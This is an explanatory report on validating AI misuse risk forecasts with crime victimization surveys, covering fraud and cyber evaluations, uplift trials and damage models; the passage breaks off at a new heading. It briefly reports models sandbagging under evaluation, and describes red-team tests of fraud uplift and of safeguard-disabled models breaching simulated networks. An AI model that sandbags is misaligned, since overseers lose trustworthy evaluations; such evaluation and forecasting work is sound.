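# Using victimization and population surveys to validate AI misuse risk estimates

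## What do capability evaluations and surveys each measure?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use AI to copy someone's voice and ask their relative for money, or a pupil might use an AI "nudify" app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. Governments and AI developers want to know how much misuse to expect. Much of what they know comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, in this case on tasks that would help someone commit a crime or cause harm. Analysts combine the scores with a good deal of judgement to make misuse risk estimates, which are forecasts of how often, or how severely, people will cause harm with AI.

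Criminologists measure crime with victimization surveys, a method older than capability evaluations. Interviewers ask a sample of the public whether they were victims of listed crimes in a set period, including crimes they didn't report to the police. An evaluation measures what a model can do, while a survey measures harm at the other end of a long sequence of events, and many things in between can affect whether a capability leads to more victims. Analysts might still want to use a survey as ground truth, a measurement they trust enough to judge whether a prediction was right. If a model has made fraud easier, there should be more defrauded people, and a large enough survey should find them.

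### From a cloned voice to a survey answer

Suppose a caller uses a copy of a young man's voice to tell the man's grandmother that he is in jail and needs money. Several things have to happen before a survey can record that call.

For a criminal to defraud a grandmother with a cloned voice, a model must first be able to copy her grandson's voice. Evaluators can test this directly by playing copies and genuine recordings to listeners. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook the copy for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. The criminal then has to hear of the tool, get past any safeguards, and prefer it to the older method of disguising their own voice with sobbing and a bad phone line. The attempt requires a recording of the grandson, the grandmother's number and a bank account to receive the money. It succeeds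 if she believes the voice and her bank lets the payment through. Afterwards she has to notice the fraud, probably by ringing her grandson. A survey records it only if she is in the sample and tells the interviewer.

| Stage | In the scam | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model copies the voice convincingly | Evaluators, directly |
| Adoption | A criminal picks the tool over older methods | Analysts of usage data, in part; police, in cases they solve |
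| Attempt | The criminal phones the grandmother | Interviewers, if she recognises the scam and they ask about failed attempts |
| Success | She sends the money | Interviewers, if she later realises |
| Noticing | She learns of the fraud, and perhaps of the AI | Interviewers, through her account alone |
| Telling | She describes it in an interview | Interviewers, directly |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes work near the top of this table. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Its researchers also have subject experts play the role of criminals, and they search anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of misuse. The usage data can provide evidence of adoption, but only in the conversations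 they include. None of this work measures what happens to victims such as the grandmother.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm, not just score isolated skills. That means stating what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens, and which human and physical obstacles remain. Musheno's biology example suggests how much those obstacles matter. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work,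 which is itself well short of carrying out an attack.

A hypothetical example shows how the later stages can affect a count. Criminals place 100,000 cloned-voice calls in a year, and 2 per cent succeed. Nine in ten of the 2,000 victims later realise they were cheated, and half of those also realise that the voice was artificial, so 1,800 people could tell an interviewer about a fraud and 900 about an AI fraud. The recognition rate, the share of AI-enabled crimes whose victims realise or learn that the criminal used AI, is 45 per cent. A better voice model that doubled the success rate would double the 900. A television campaign that taught every victim who noticed the fraud to recognise a cloned voice would also double it, with no change in crime. If gangs were short of bank accounts to receive the money, a better model might have no effect.

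### The evaluation gap and the missing data

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They give several reasons for it. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are named for, because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Tests do not capture the variety of real users, and nobody can list in advance every way in which a released model might fail. In experiments, some models have also sandbagged (performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere).

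The gap can go in either direction because shortcuts inflate a score and sandbagging lowers it, so a forecaster cannot just lower every result by a third. Defenders' tools have the same problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, deepfake detection software does about 50 per cent worse on real-world deepfakes than on the benchmarks researchers usually use to test it.

Observations of actual harm could help close the gap. According to the same report, AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". (Prevalence is the share of a population that experienced something in a given period.) Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which collect individual cases, and little comes from population studies. Experts have no settled view of the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion, AI-enabled sabotage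 or AI-generated sexual abuse material in schools. Some victims stay quiet out of embarrassment, and institutions have their own reasons not to report incidents.

As late as November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still took its counts of AI harms from the incident records of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Such records are good evidence that a type of crime happens, but their totals have no denominator and can rise with press attention as easily as with crime.

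### How a victimization survey works

Surveys can estimate what share of a defined population has experienced a crime. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), is a useful model because it counts fraud. ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) describes the procedure. Statisticians sample addresses from a national postal file. An interviewer calls at each sampled address, checks that people live there, and selects one person aged 16 or over at random. If that person refuses, no one else can take their place. In the year to March 2026, interviewers completed 31,350 interviews, a response rate of 48 per cent.

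The interviewer then asks screening questions. ONS's redesigned version covers 31 types of offence, including fraud. A yes leads to a "victim module", a set of detailed questions about that incident, and one respondent can complete up to six. The Office of Justice Programs' *National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) Technical Documentation* describes the same two stages in the main American survey, with screening questions followed by an incident report for each crime. The second stage is needed because a yes to a screening question may turn out to concern something that happened years ago or that was unpleasant but not a crime.

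The recall period is how far back respondents are asked to remember. It is 12 months in England and Wales and six months in the United States, where interviewers question the same household every six months for a total of seven interviews. The shorter period costs more but misses fewer incidents. The National Academies report that asking about 12 months generally cut the number of incidents people mentioned by about 30 per cent. People also report older crimes as if they happened within the period, an error statisticians call telescoping.

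Weighting is the last step. If young men make up a tenth of the population but a twentieth of the respondents, statisticians count each young man's answers twice. They then scale the sample up to the population. According to ONS figures, England and Wales have about 49 million people aged 16 and over, so each respondent represents roughly 1,600 people, and one more or one fewer victim in the sample changes the national estimate by about 1,600.

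This is why every survey figure comes with a margin of error. The Bureau of Justice Statistics gives a worked example from 2023, when interviewers spoke to 226,480 Americans. The estimated rate of violent victimization was 22.5 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, with a standard error of 1.03. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 22.5 ± 1.96 × 1.03, or roughly 20.5 to 24.6. Even with a sample that size, and for a fairly common crime, the uncertainty is about 9 per cent either way. (Fraud, incidentally, is not among the crimes that the Bureau lists for this survey.)

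### Youth surveys, police polls and complaint data

Youth surveys cover an age group that adult surveys leave out. This matters for nudify apps because schools have reported pupils using them on one another. In April 2025, ONS stopped interviewing 10- to 15-year-olds face to face and moved to an online survey, with a sample drawn from the Department for Education's pupil database. The first results are due in autumn 2026. Researchers often reach young people through schools or online panels, and may ask what they have seen or done as well as what they have suffered.

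Police polls ask officers or investigators what they have come across in their work. If 60 per cent say they have encountered an AI-enabled scam, that is a share of investigators, not of the public. Twenty of them may be describing the same case, and none will have met the victims who did not report the crime. However, investigators have access to seized phones and confessions, which show criminals' methods that victims rarely see.

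Complaint data count the crimes that victims chose to report to an authority or hotline. Among crimes that the survey and the police both cover, people report about 42 per cent to the police, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). The share is much lower for fraud. In the year to June 2026, ONS estimated 4.5 million incidents from the survey, while Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly. That is about one report for every thirteen incidents, though the two figures do not cover quite the same victims or months. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that the survey includes offences that people rarely report to the police, such as scam emails, which explains part of the difference.

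Complaint counts also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of crime. Direct reports to Report Fraud rose by 15 per cent that year, and ONS attributes some of the increase to a better reporting system. The City of London Police found that reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, which could reflect more AI-enabled fraud, greater awareness of voice cloning among victims, or both.

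### What validation requires

Validating a misuse risk estimate requires a prediction and a measurement of the same quantity, in the same population, over the same period. If an evaluation finds that 80 per cent of listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real one, researchers still have to estimate how many victims that implies before they have such a prediction.

ONS estimated about 4.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2025. Around 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those, which leaves 0.9 million. A forecast of a million "frauds" would therefore be wrong by a factor of four if it meant all incidents, but nearly right if it meant losses that were not fully reimbursed. On sexual deepfakes, Bengio and colleagues cite one survey in which 15 per cent of UK adults had seen deepfake pornography, and another, of over 16,000 people in ten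 countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. The first measures exposure and the second victimization, so they test different forecasts. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, an Australian study, found that half its respondents feared harm from AI or AI-enabled crime, but this is not evidence of how many had suffered it.

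Differences in population and period are harder to notice. The England and Wales survey leaves out tourists and people living in care homes, student halls and prisons, so it can't test a forecast of fraud against the elderly for some of the people most exposed to it. The estimates that ONS published in October 2026 come from interviews held from July 2025 to June 2026 about crimes over a 23-month period, from July 2024 to May 2026. That period includes all of 2025, but ONS's headline figure does not isolate that year, so it does not match a forecast for calendar year 2025.

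Even if all three match, the survey can still be wrong, because some victims forget or don't disclose what happened, and some respondents are counted as victims although they were not (false positives). Whether a measurement can serve as ground truth depends on the claim it is used to test.

A single well-documented case is enough to show that AI-enabled crime occurs, and there are many, including some in which executives authorised transfers of millions to impostors. Surveys are for estimating how common the crime is. They are a poor way to show that it occurs at all, since a handful of yes answers in a large sample may all be mistakes.

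The remaining claim, about how much AI added, is the subject of most misuse forecasts and the hardest to check. ONS found 11 per cent more fraud in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, because of a 13 per cent rise in bank and credit account fraud, a category that includes the use of other people's card details. Those figures don't show how many of the extra incidents involved AI, or how many would have happened without it. A victim may well know that the voice on the phone was fake, but not whether the same gang would otherwise have used a human actor to call her. Attribution means establishing that a criminal used AI, which model it was, and whether the crime would have happened anyway, and a victim can at best help with the first.

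### Which crimes are surveyable

A survey can measure a crime only if the crime is frequent, an identifiable victim notices it, and someone in the sample can report it.

A survey can find no victims of a crime that affects thousands of people a year. If nobody in a simple random sample of n people has suffered a crime, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its prevalence is about 3/n. With 31,350 respondents, that is one person in 10,450, or about 4,700 victims in a population of 49 million. A crime must be far more common for the survey to track its trend. ONS estimates 54,000 robberies a year, which means about 35 victims in the sample if each was robbed once. It prefers police figures for robbery because, with so few victims, the survey estimate fluctuates from year to year.

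Consumer fraud, at 4.5 million incidents, is easily common enough for a survey to measure. Most victims eventually notice that money is missing, but they may not notice that AI was used. National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned* describes criminals who ring older people with a bogus "lifestyle survey", clone the voice of the person who answers, and use the clone to fake consent to direct debits. The victim may never hear the clone, so she could truthfully report a fraud and say that she knew of no AI involvement.

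Sexual deepfakes partly meet the conditions. They are frequent enough if the 2.2 per cent figure is roughly right. But if someone puts a person's picture through a nudify app and shows the result to nobody, or only to friends, that person has no way of knowing, so a survey can count only the images that victims have found out about. Many victims are also too young for the adult sample.

Household surveys exclude crimes against businesses, so they don't measure corporate intrusion. Surveys of organisations can measure some of it. ONS cites one in which 19 per cent of UK businesses had been victims of at least one cybercrime in the past year. But the respondent answers for the whole firm, and may not know about an intruder who copied files and left. One break-in at a bank or a hospital system can also do more harm than thousands of small ones, and a sample will usually miss it.

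Pollsters can measure what the public believes, but they cannot count the victims of influence operations by asking respondents. People who are manipulated almost by definition don't notice it, since Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness. In one experiment they list, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 per cent detected the slant.

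Surveys cannot validate forecasts of a biological attack, even though its victims would know that they were ill. Surveys cannot interview people who have died, which is why the England and Wales survey excludes homicide. More importantly, such an attack has probably not happened in the survey year, and nobody would need a survey to discover it if it had.

The absence of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is very weak evidence about the risk of one. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The first forecast implies a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe and the second 99 per cent, so ten quiet years would do little to resolve their tenfold disagreement. At a constant risk, it would take about 300 years without an attack to reject the 1 per cent forecast at the 95 per cent level, and no one expects AI models to stay constant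 that long. Surveying more people would not help, because attacks are too rare. A good record of forecasting fraud would not make a forecaster's biological estimates more credible either. A fraudster needs a phone and a bank account, whereas Musheno's pathway to a pathogen requires materials and laboratory work that a model cannot supply. Evidence on those steps has to come from trials like the one with 153 participants.

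## How is a capability score turned into a prediction that can be checked?

To turn a capability score into a predicted number of crimes, a forecaster has to estimate how many criminals will use the model, how often they will try, how much more often they will succeed, and how much harm each success will do. Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways of estimating these numbers. Some come from experiments, but many are expert guesses.

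### The UK's fraud evaluation

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed capability evaluation for fraud, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al.). It tested 14 large language models on three crimes. In a romance scam, the criminal builds a relationship with someone on a dating site and then asks for money. In CEO impersonation, the criminal poses as an executive and tells an employee to transfer funds. In identity theft, the criminal uses someone's personal data without permission, typically to get into their accounts.

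The researchers used UK fraud law and records of past incidents to divide a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up. They wrote versions of each crime for a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with them, and an organised group, which made nine scenarios. Police and policy officials who work on fraud then checked the scenarios for realism. Each test was a conversation of 12 turns, since a real offender would probably not stop after one question. The researchers ran 1,674 conversations, which produced 20,088 evaluations.

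GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two six-point scales that the researchers developed with the same officials. On the "actionability" scale, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work, and 4 is material ready for use in a fraud. Levels 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks with little human help. The "information access" scale rates whether the model gathered information better than an ordinary web search would. Its scores agreed with those of human experts fairly well on actionability (a coefficient of 0.72, compared with 0.85 between humans) and about as well as humans agreed with each other on information access.

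Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5 per cent scored 1 or 2. The choice of model had the largest effect on actionability. These are the average scores that Mai and colleagues estimated for four of the models, in conversations that did not state a criminal purpose:

| Model | Actionability (1–6) | Information access (1–6) |
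|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| o4-mini | 2.08 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored | 3.26 | 2.85 |

The Llama model, whose safety training someone has partly undone, scored highest on actionability despite its small size. Newer or larger models did not generally score higher than older or smaller ones. Of the answers from the two "uncensored" models in the test, 22.5 per cent were ready to use or better. So the scores mostly measure willingness to help, and a forecaster would be wrong to read them as a measure of skill.

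These scores don't predict how many romance scams will occur, and they are compatible with either a large increase in fraud or none. The scale only ranks answers, so an answer that scores 4 won't necessarily lead to twice as much fraud as one that scores 2. The average over 14 models doesn't show what a criminal could obtain, because a criminal can pick the most permissive model and ask again. If each answer from an uncensored model had an independent 22.5 per cent chance of being usable, five tries would produce at least one usable answer 72 per cent of the time. But an experienced romance scammer already has scripts that work, and another one may add nothing.

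The evaluation also had no group of people doing the same tasks with a search engine, so the comparison with web search depends on experts' intuition. It covered only text, and AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that generated images, audio and video may give criminals a different amount of uplift. The results therefore can't be used to predict how likely a grandmother is to believe a cloned voice.

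### From scores to success rates

Trials on people produce a number much closer to what a forecaster needs. Mai and colleagues describe one by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, who had six language models write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away information or clicking a harmful link) and tested the emails on older volunteers. The emails deceived 11 per cent of the volunteers. This measured success rate fits between the criminal's attempt and the victim's loss in the chain from capability to harm.

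To turn the 11 per cent into a forecast, a forecaster has to multiply it by the number of people criminals reach, not the number of emails they send, because it is a share of people. Outside a trial, a spam filter may stop the email, or the recipient's bank may stop the payment. The forecaster also needs to know how many people human-written emails would have deceived. Suppose criminals reach a million older people in a year, and human-written emails would deceive 8 per cent of them. Then 110,000 people fall for the AI-written emails, but AI is responsible for only 30,000 of them. If human-written emails deceived just as many people, AI would be responsible for none, unless it also let criminals reach more people.

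*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard design for measuring this difference. One group of participants does a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, another has an AI model as well, and the model also attempts the task alone. Uplift is the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. The model's solo attempts show whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on its output. If people without AI can't do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has made a new kind of offender possible.

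Estimating harm from a ratio requires a baseline, because a fivefold uplift could take a success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent or from 10 to 50 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making trials large enough to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give fivefold as an example. That threshold may suit biological weapons, but it is far too high for a common crime. England and Wales have about 4.5 million fraud incidents a year, so a 10 per cent increase would mean 450,000 more.

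Researchers also can't ethically ask participants in these trials to defraud strangers, so they have to use a safe substitute task and hope that performance on it carries over. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing substitutes on similar tasks first, and accepting one if performance on it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. A substitute could pass that test and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

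Models also change faster than anyone can run trials. The same researchers suggest fitting a regression to past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, then running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worryingly high. The idea is sensible, but there is little usable data for the regression. They say existing uplift studies have too few participants, often lack control groups, and differ too much in method to compare.

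### Will criminals use it?

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave out whether criminals adopt the tool. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes this its main objection to capability evaluations. Risk assessment in other fields asks what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it will be. A capability evaluation identifies something that could go wrong but gives only partial information about how often it will happen. Frequency also depends on whether the tool cuts criminals' costs, lets them attack more people at once, requires little skill, and gets past existing defences. Severity depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new offenders.

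Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. One might have expected a surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because language models write fluent emails at almost no cost. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If the loss of free domains affected phishing more than the arrival of AI-written emails did, the work of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing.

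Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that evaluators may be measuring the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would not help such a scammer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release and relies partly on complaints. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may just be slow. Events in 2026 suggest that it can be slow and then speed up. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.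 According to Martin's later article, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency thought the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which a test of whether a model can do something new would have missed.

### A model of cyberattack damage

The fullest attempt to include these missing factors comes from the AI risk organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate annual damage in dollars, in six steps.

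They begin by choosing nine scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Their most detailed example is ransomware against small firms, in which a gang of about ten people copies a firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands money.

Next they write each scenario as a multiplication:

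annual damage = number of gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × damage per success

To succeed, the gang has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the data. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang's chance of success is the product of its chances of completing each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones.

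The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI, which the researchers took from industry reports, police cases and expert review. For the small-firm scenario, they assume 10 gangs each make 200 attacks a year with a 6.4 per cent chance of success, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. A typical successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, because only about 30 per cent of victims pay the ransom. The total cost is about $102 million a year.

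They then choose benchmarks to indicate how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and link each factor in the multiplication to one benchmark. Some links are loose. For example, they link the size of the ransom to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, but note that ransoms may not be closely related to either benchmark.

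The fifth step, expert elicitation, turns benchmark scores into uplift. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They estimated, for instance, how likely a gang would be to get into a small firm's network with a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After an online discussion, they answered again. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios.

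Finally, the researchers put everything into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each has a probability distribution that depends on the ones leading into it. A computer draws a value for every quantity, multiplies them to get a year's damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. For the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues give these results from 100,000 draws, using the language model's estimates:

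| | Without AI (single estimate) | Best AI of late 2025: most likely value (90% range) | AI that solves both benchmarks: most likely value (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Annual damage | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

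AI seems to make attacks less successful here because the columns contain different kinds of number. The baseline of 6.4 per cent is the product of the best guesses for each step, while the other columns give the peak of a skewed distribution, which is well below its average. Multiplying the most likely values for the same steps with late-2025 AI gives about 11 per cent, which is the fairer comparison with the baseline.

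The ranges are more informative than the peaks. With late-2025 AI, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts also estimated this scenario, and their increases were much larger than the language model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Across all nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised expected damage in seven and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues think the declines are partly an artefact, because the language model sometimes gave narrower ranges than the lopsided baseline, which pulled the average down. They warn readers not to treat the results as a forecast of real risk.

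This only partly answers Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection. The multiplication has separate terms for the number of attackers, their activity and the damage they do, all of which a benchmark score leaves out. But the model assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI and has full access to its dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't account for adoption, which was their main concern. It also assumes that defences stay the same however much damage attackers do. In reality, higher losses would persuade firms to spend more on security, and higher profits would attract more gangs.

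It's also unclear whether breaking the problem into parts gives a better answer than asking experts for the total. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree. But an expert estimating total damage may allow for defenders' reactions that the separate parts leave out. Asking for both would help, since a large gap between the answers would suggest that the breakdown had missed something.

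The model's baseline has had a rough check against real data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the gangs in the baseline, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The figures agree reasonably well for such a crude calculation, but they support only the baseline. AI's effect has not been tested this way, and a survey of firms could not test it for this scenario, because the sample would almost never include a victim of one of the 128 successful attacks.

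### What a test network leaves out

Test conditions limit a forecast as much as the choice of model does. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title broke into that network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

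Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into the network in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, so there is little doubt that the model can reliably break into this network.

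That rate can't be applied directly to real companies, because Zero Energy had no security team to notice the intruder and respond, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If defenders had caught half of the attacks in time, the success rate would have halved, but the test didn't measure how many they would have caught. Real companies also differ from Zero Energy and from one another, and repeating the same test would not measure the effect of defenders or of these differences.

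AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes what a criminal could do after getting around them, or with an equally capable model that had none. Criminals may eventually have such a model. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps. A forecaster could use the Zero Energy result to predict what attackers will be able to do next year, but would have to add estimates of criminals' access, defenders' reactions and the mix of targets. The low cost is evidence that criminals would adopt such attacks, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to take up cheap ones.

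### Expected deaths from an engineered epidemic

Some forecasts include all the steps and still cannot be checked. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, converts biology test results into an estimate of deaths from one threat, an individual or very small group who starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection, and would try in a given year, then by the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

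The prediction is conditional on what the AI can do. Suppose a randomised trial found that a model enabled a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts judged the model's help with planning an attack to be satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

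The expected figure is an average over many possible years in which nobody dies and a very few in which millions might, so no survey could distinguish an expected 2,000 deaths a year from 14,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths a year once AI had crossed the threshold. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had seen Righetti's numbers first, and agreement among forecasters is not observed data. Researchers can, however, check the condition about graduates in the laboratory. The 153-person trial of mid-2025 models is an early example.

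### Writing a forecast that a survey can check

Official warnings about AI and crime are often too vague to be proved wrong. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 that Britain might soon see a larger increase in cyber incidents than ever before. He may well be right, but the warning doesn't specify which incidents, how large a rise, or how likely it is. A survey can check a forecast only if the forecast states the type of crime, the population, the period, and the predicted change with an interval around it.

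The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a survey finds that phone scammers who impersonate a relative or an official cheated 200,000 adults last year. From trials, a forecaster estimates with 90 per cent confidence that voice cloning raises a scammer's success rate by 10 to 100 per cent. From police cases and usage data, the forecaster estimates with the same confidence that 5 to 50 per cent of these scammers will adopt it next year. Multiplying the adoption rate by the increase in success gives the proportional increase in victims. If the two are independent and lognormally distributed, the median estimate is 16 per cent times 32 per cent, or 5 per cent more victims, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 25 per cent.

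That is only AI's contribution, but the survey will measure all impersonation fraud. If other causes could move the total by up to 10 per cent either way, the forecast becomes a rise of about 6 per cent, with an interval from a 6 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise. Leaving out the other causes would make the interval too narrow.

| Element | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crime type | The offence as the survey defines it, and whether failed attempts count | Phone impersonation fraud in which the victim lost money |
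| Population | The people the survey represents | Adults aged 16 and over in private households in England and Wales |
| Period | When the crimes happen, and which survey results will settle the forecast | Crimes in 2027, from interviews that cover that year |
| Predicted change | The change in the total, from a stated baseline, and how much of it is due to AI | Up 6 per cent from 200,000 to 212,000 victims, with AI alone adding about 5 per cent |
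| Interval | A range, with the probability that it contains the result | 90 per cent: 188,000 to 256,000 victims |

The forecaster should publish the forecast before the survey results come out, along with the conditions it depends on, such as banks keeping their present payment checks. If a condition fails, the forecast no longer applies. Publishing the conditions in advance prevents the forecaster from inventing one later to excuse a wrong forecast.

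The interval in the example includes a fall in fraud, so the forecast would count as correct even if fraud fell while AI was pushing it up. One result inside the range is weak evidence, because a wide enough range, such as the $9 million to $1.7 billion for ransomware, will contain almost any result. Forecasters earn trust over many forecasts, if about nine in ten of their 90 per cent intervals contain the result and the intervals are narrower than those made by extending last year's trend.

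## What do surveys of adults find about AI-enabled crime?

Several large surveys of adults have included questions about AI and crime. Together they measure worry, exposure to criminals' attempts, victimization and financial loss. Only the data on victimization and financial loss can test a forecast of harm.

### Fear of AI-enabled crime

In July and August 2024, the Australian Institute of Criminology asked 6,292 people about AI in an addition to its yearly cybercrime survey. It drew adult internet users from market-research panels, using quotas to match the population by age, sex and place of residence. It then weighted the answers to correct for the panels' higher education and heavier internet use. Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements. According to *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, 49.7 per cent agreed that they were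 worried about becoming victims of a crime involving AI, and 18.7 per cent agreed that this was likely to happen to them within 12 months.

Respondents did not give probabilities, so the 18.7 per cent is not a forecast that nearly a fifth of Australians would become victims. Someone who put their own risk at 30 per cent and someone who put it at zero could both reasonably disagree that victimization was likely. Half the sample neither agreed nor disagreed, or gave no view. The institute could ask the same people a year later what had happened, but that would test how well they judge their own risk, not how many crimes a model had made possible.

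Groups that worry less about crime can still have higher rates of victimization. For almost every listed technology, respondents under 35 were less likely than older ones to expect that someone would use it against them or a person they knew. Yet in the institute's 2025 survey, younger people were more likely to have been victims of cybercrime. The two results cover different offences, so they don't prove that young people are wrong about AI, but they are a good reason not to use worry as a proxy for victimization.

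Respondents also worried about a wide range of misuses. They most often expected location tracking to affect them or someone they knew (45.5 per cent), followed by password cracking (44.5 per cent). Fewer (38.7 per cent) expected impersonation to trick their contacts out of money or information. An evaluation of how well a chatbot helps with romance scams has no bearing on location tracking. Fear is still worth measuring for other purposes, since earlier research found that people who fear online crime avoid banking and shopping online.

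### How many adults lose money to scams

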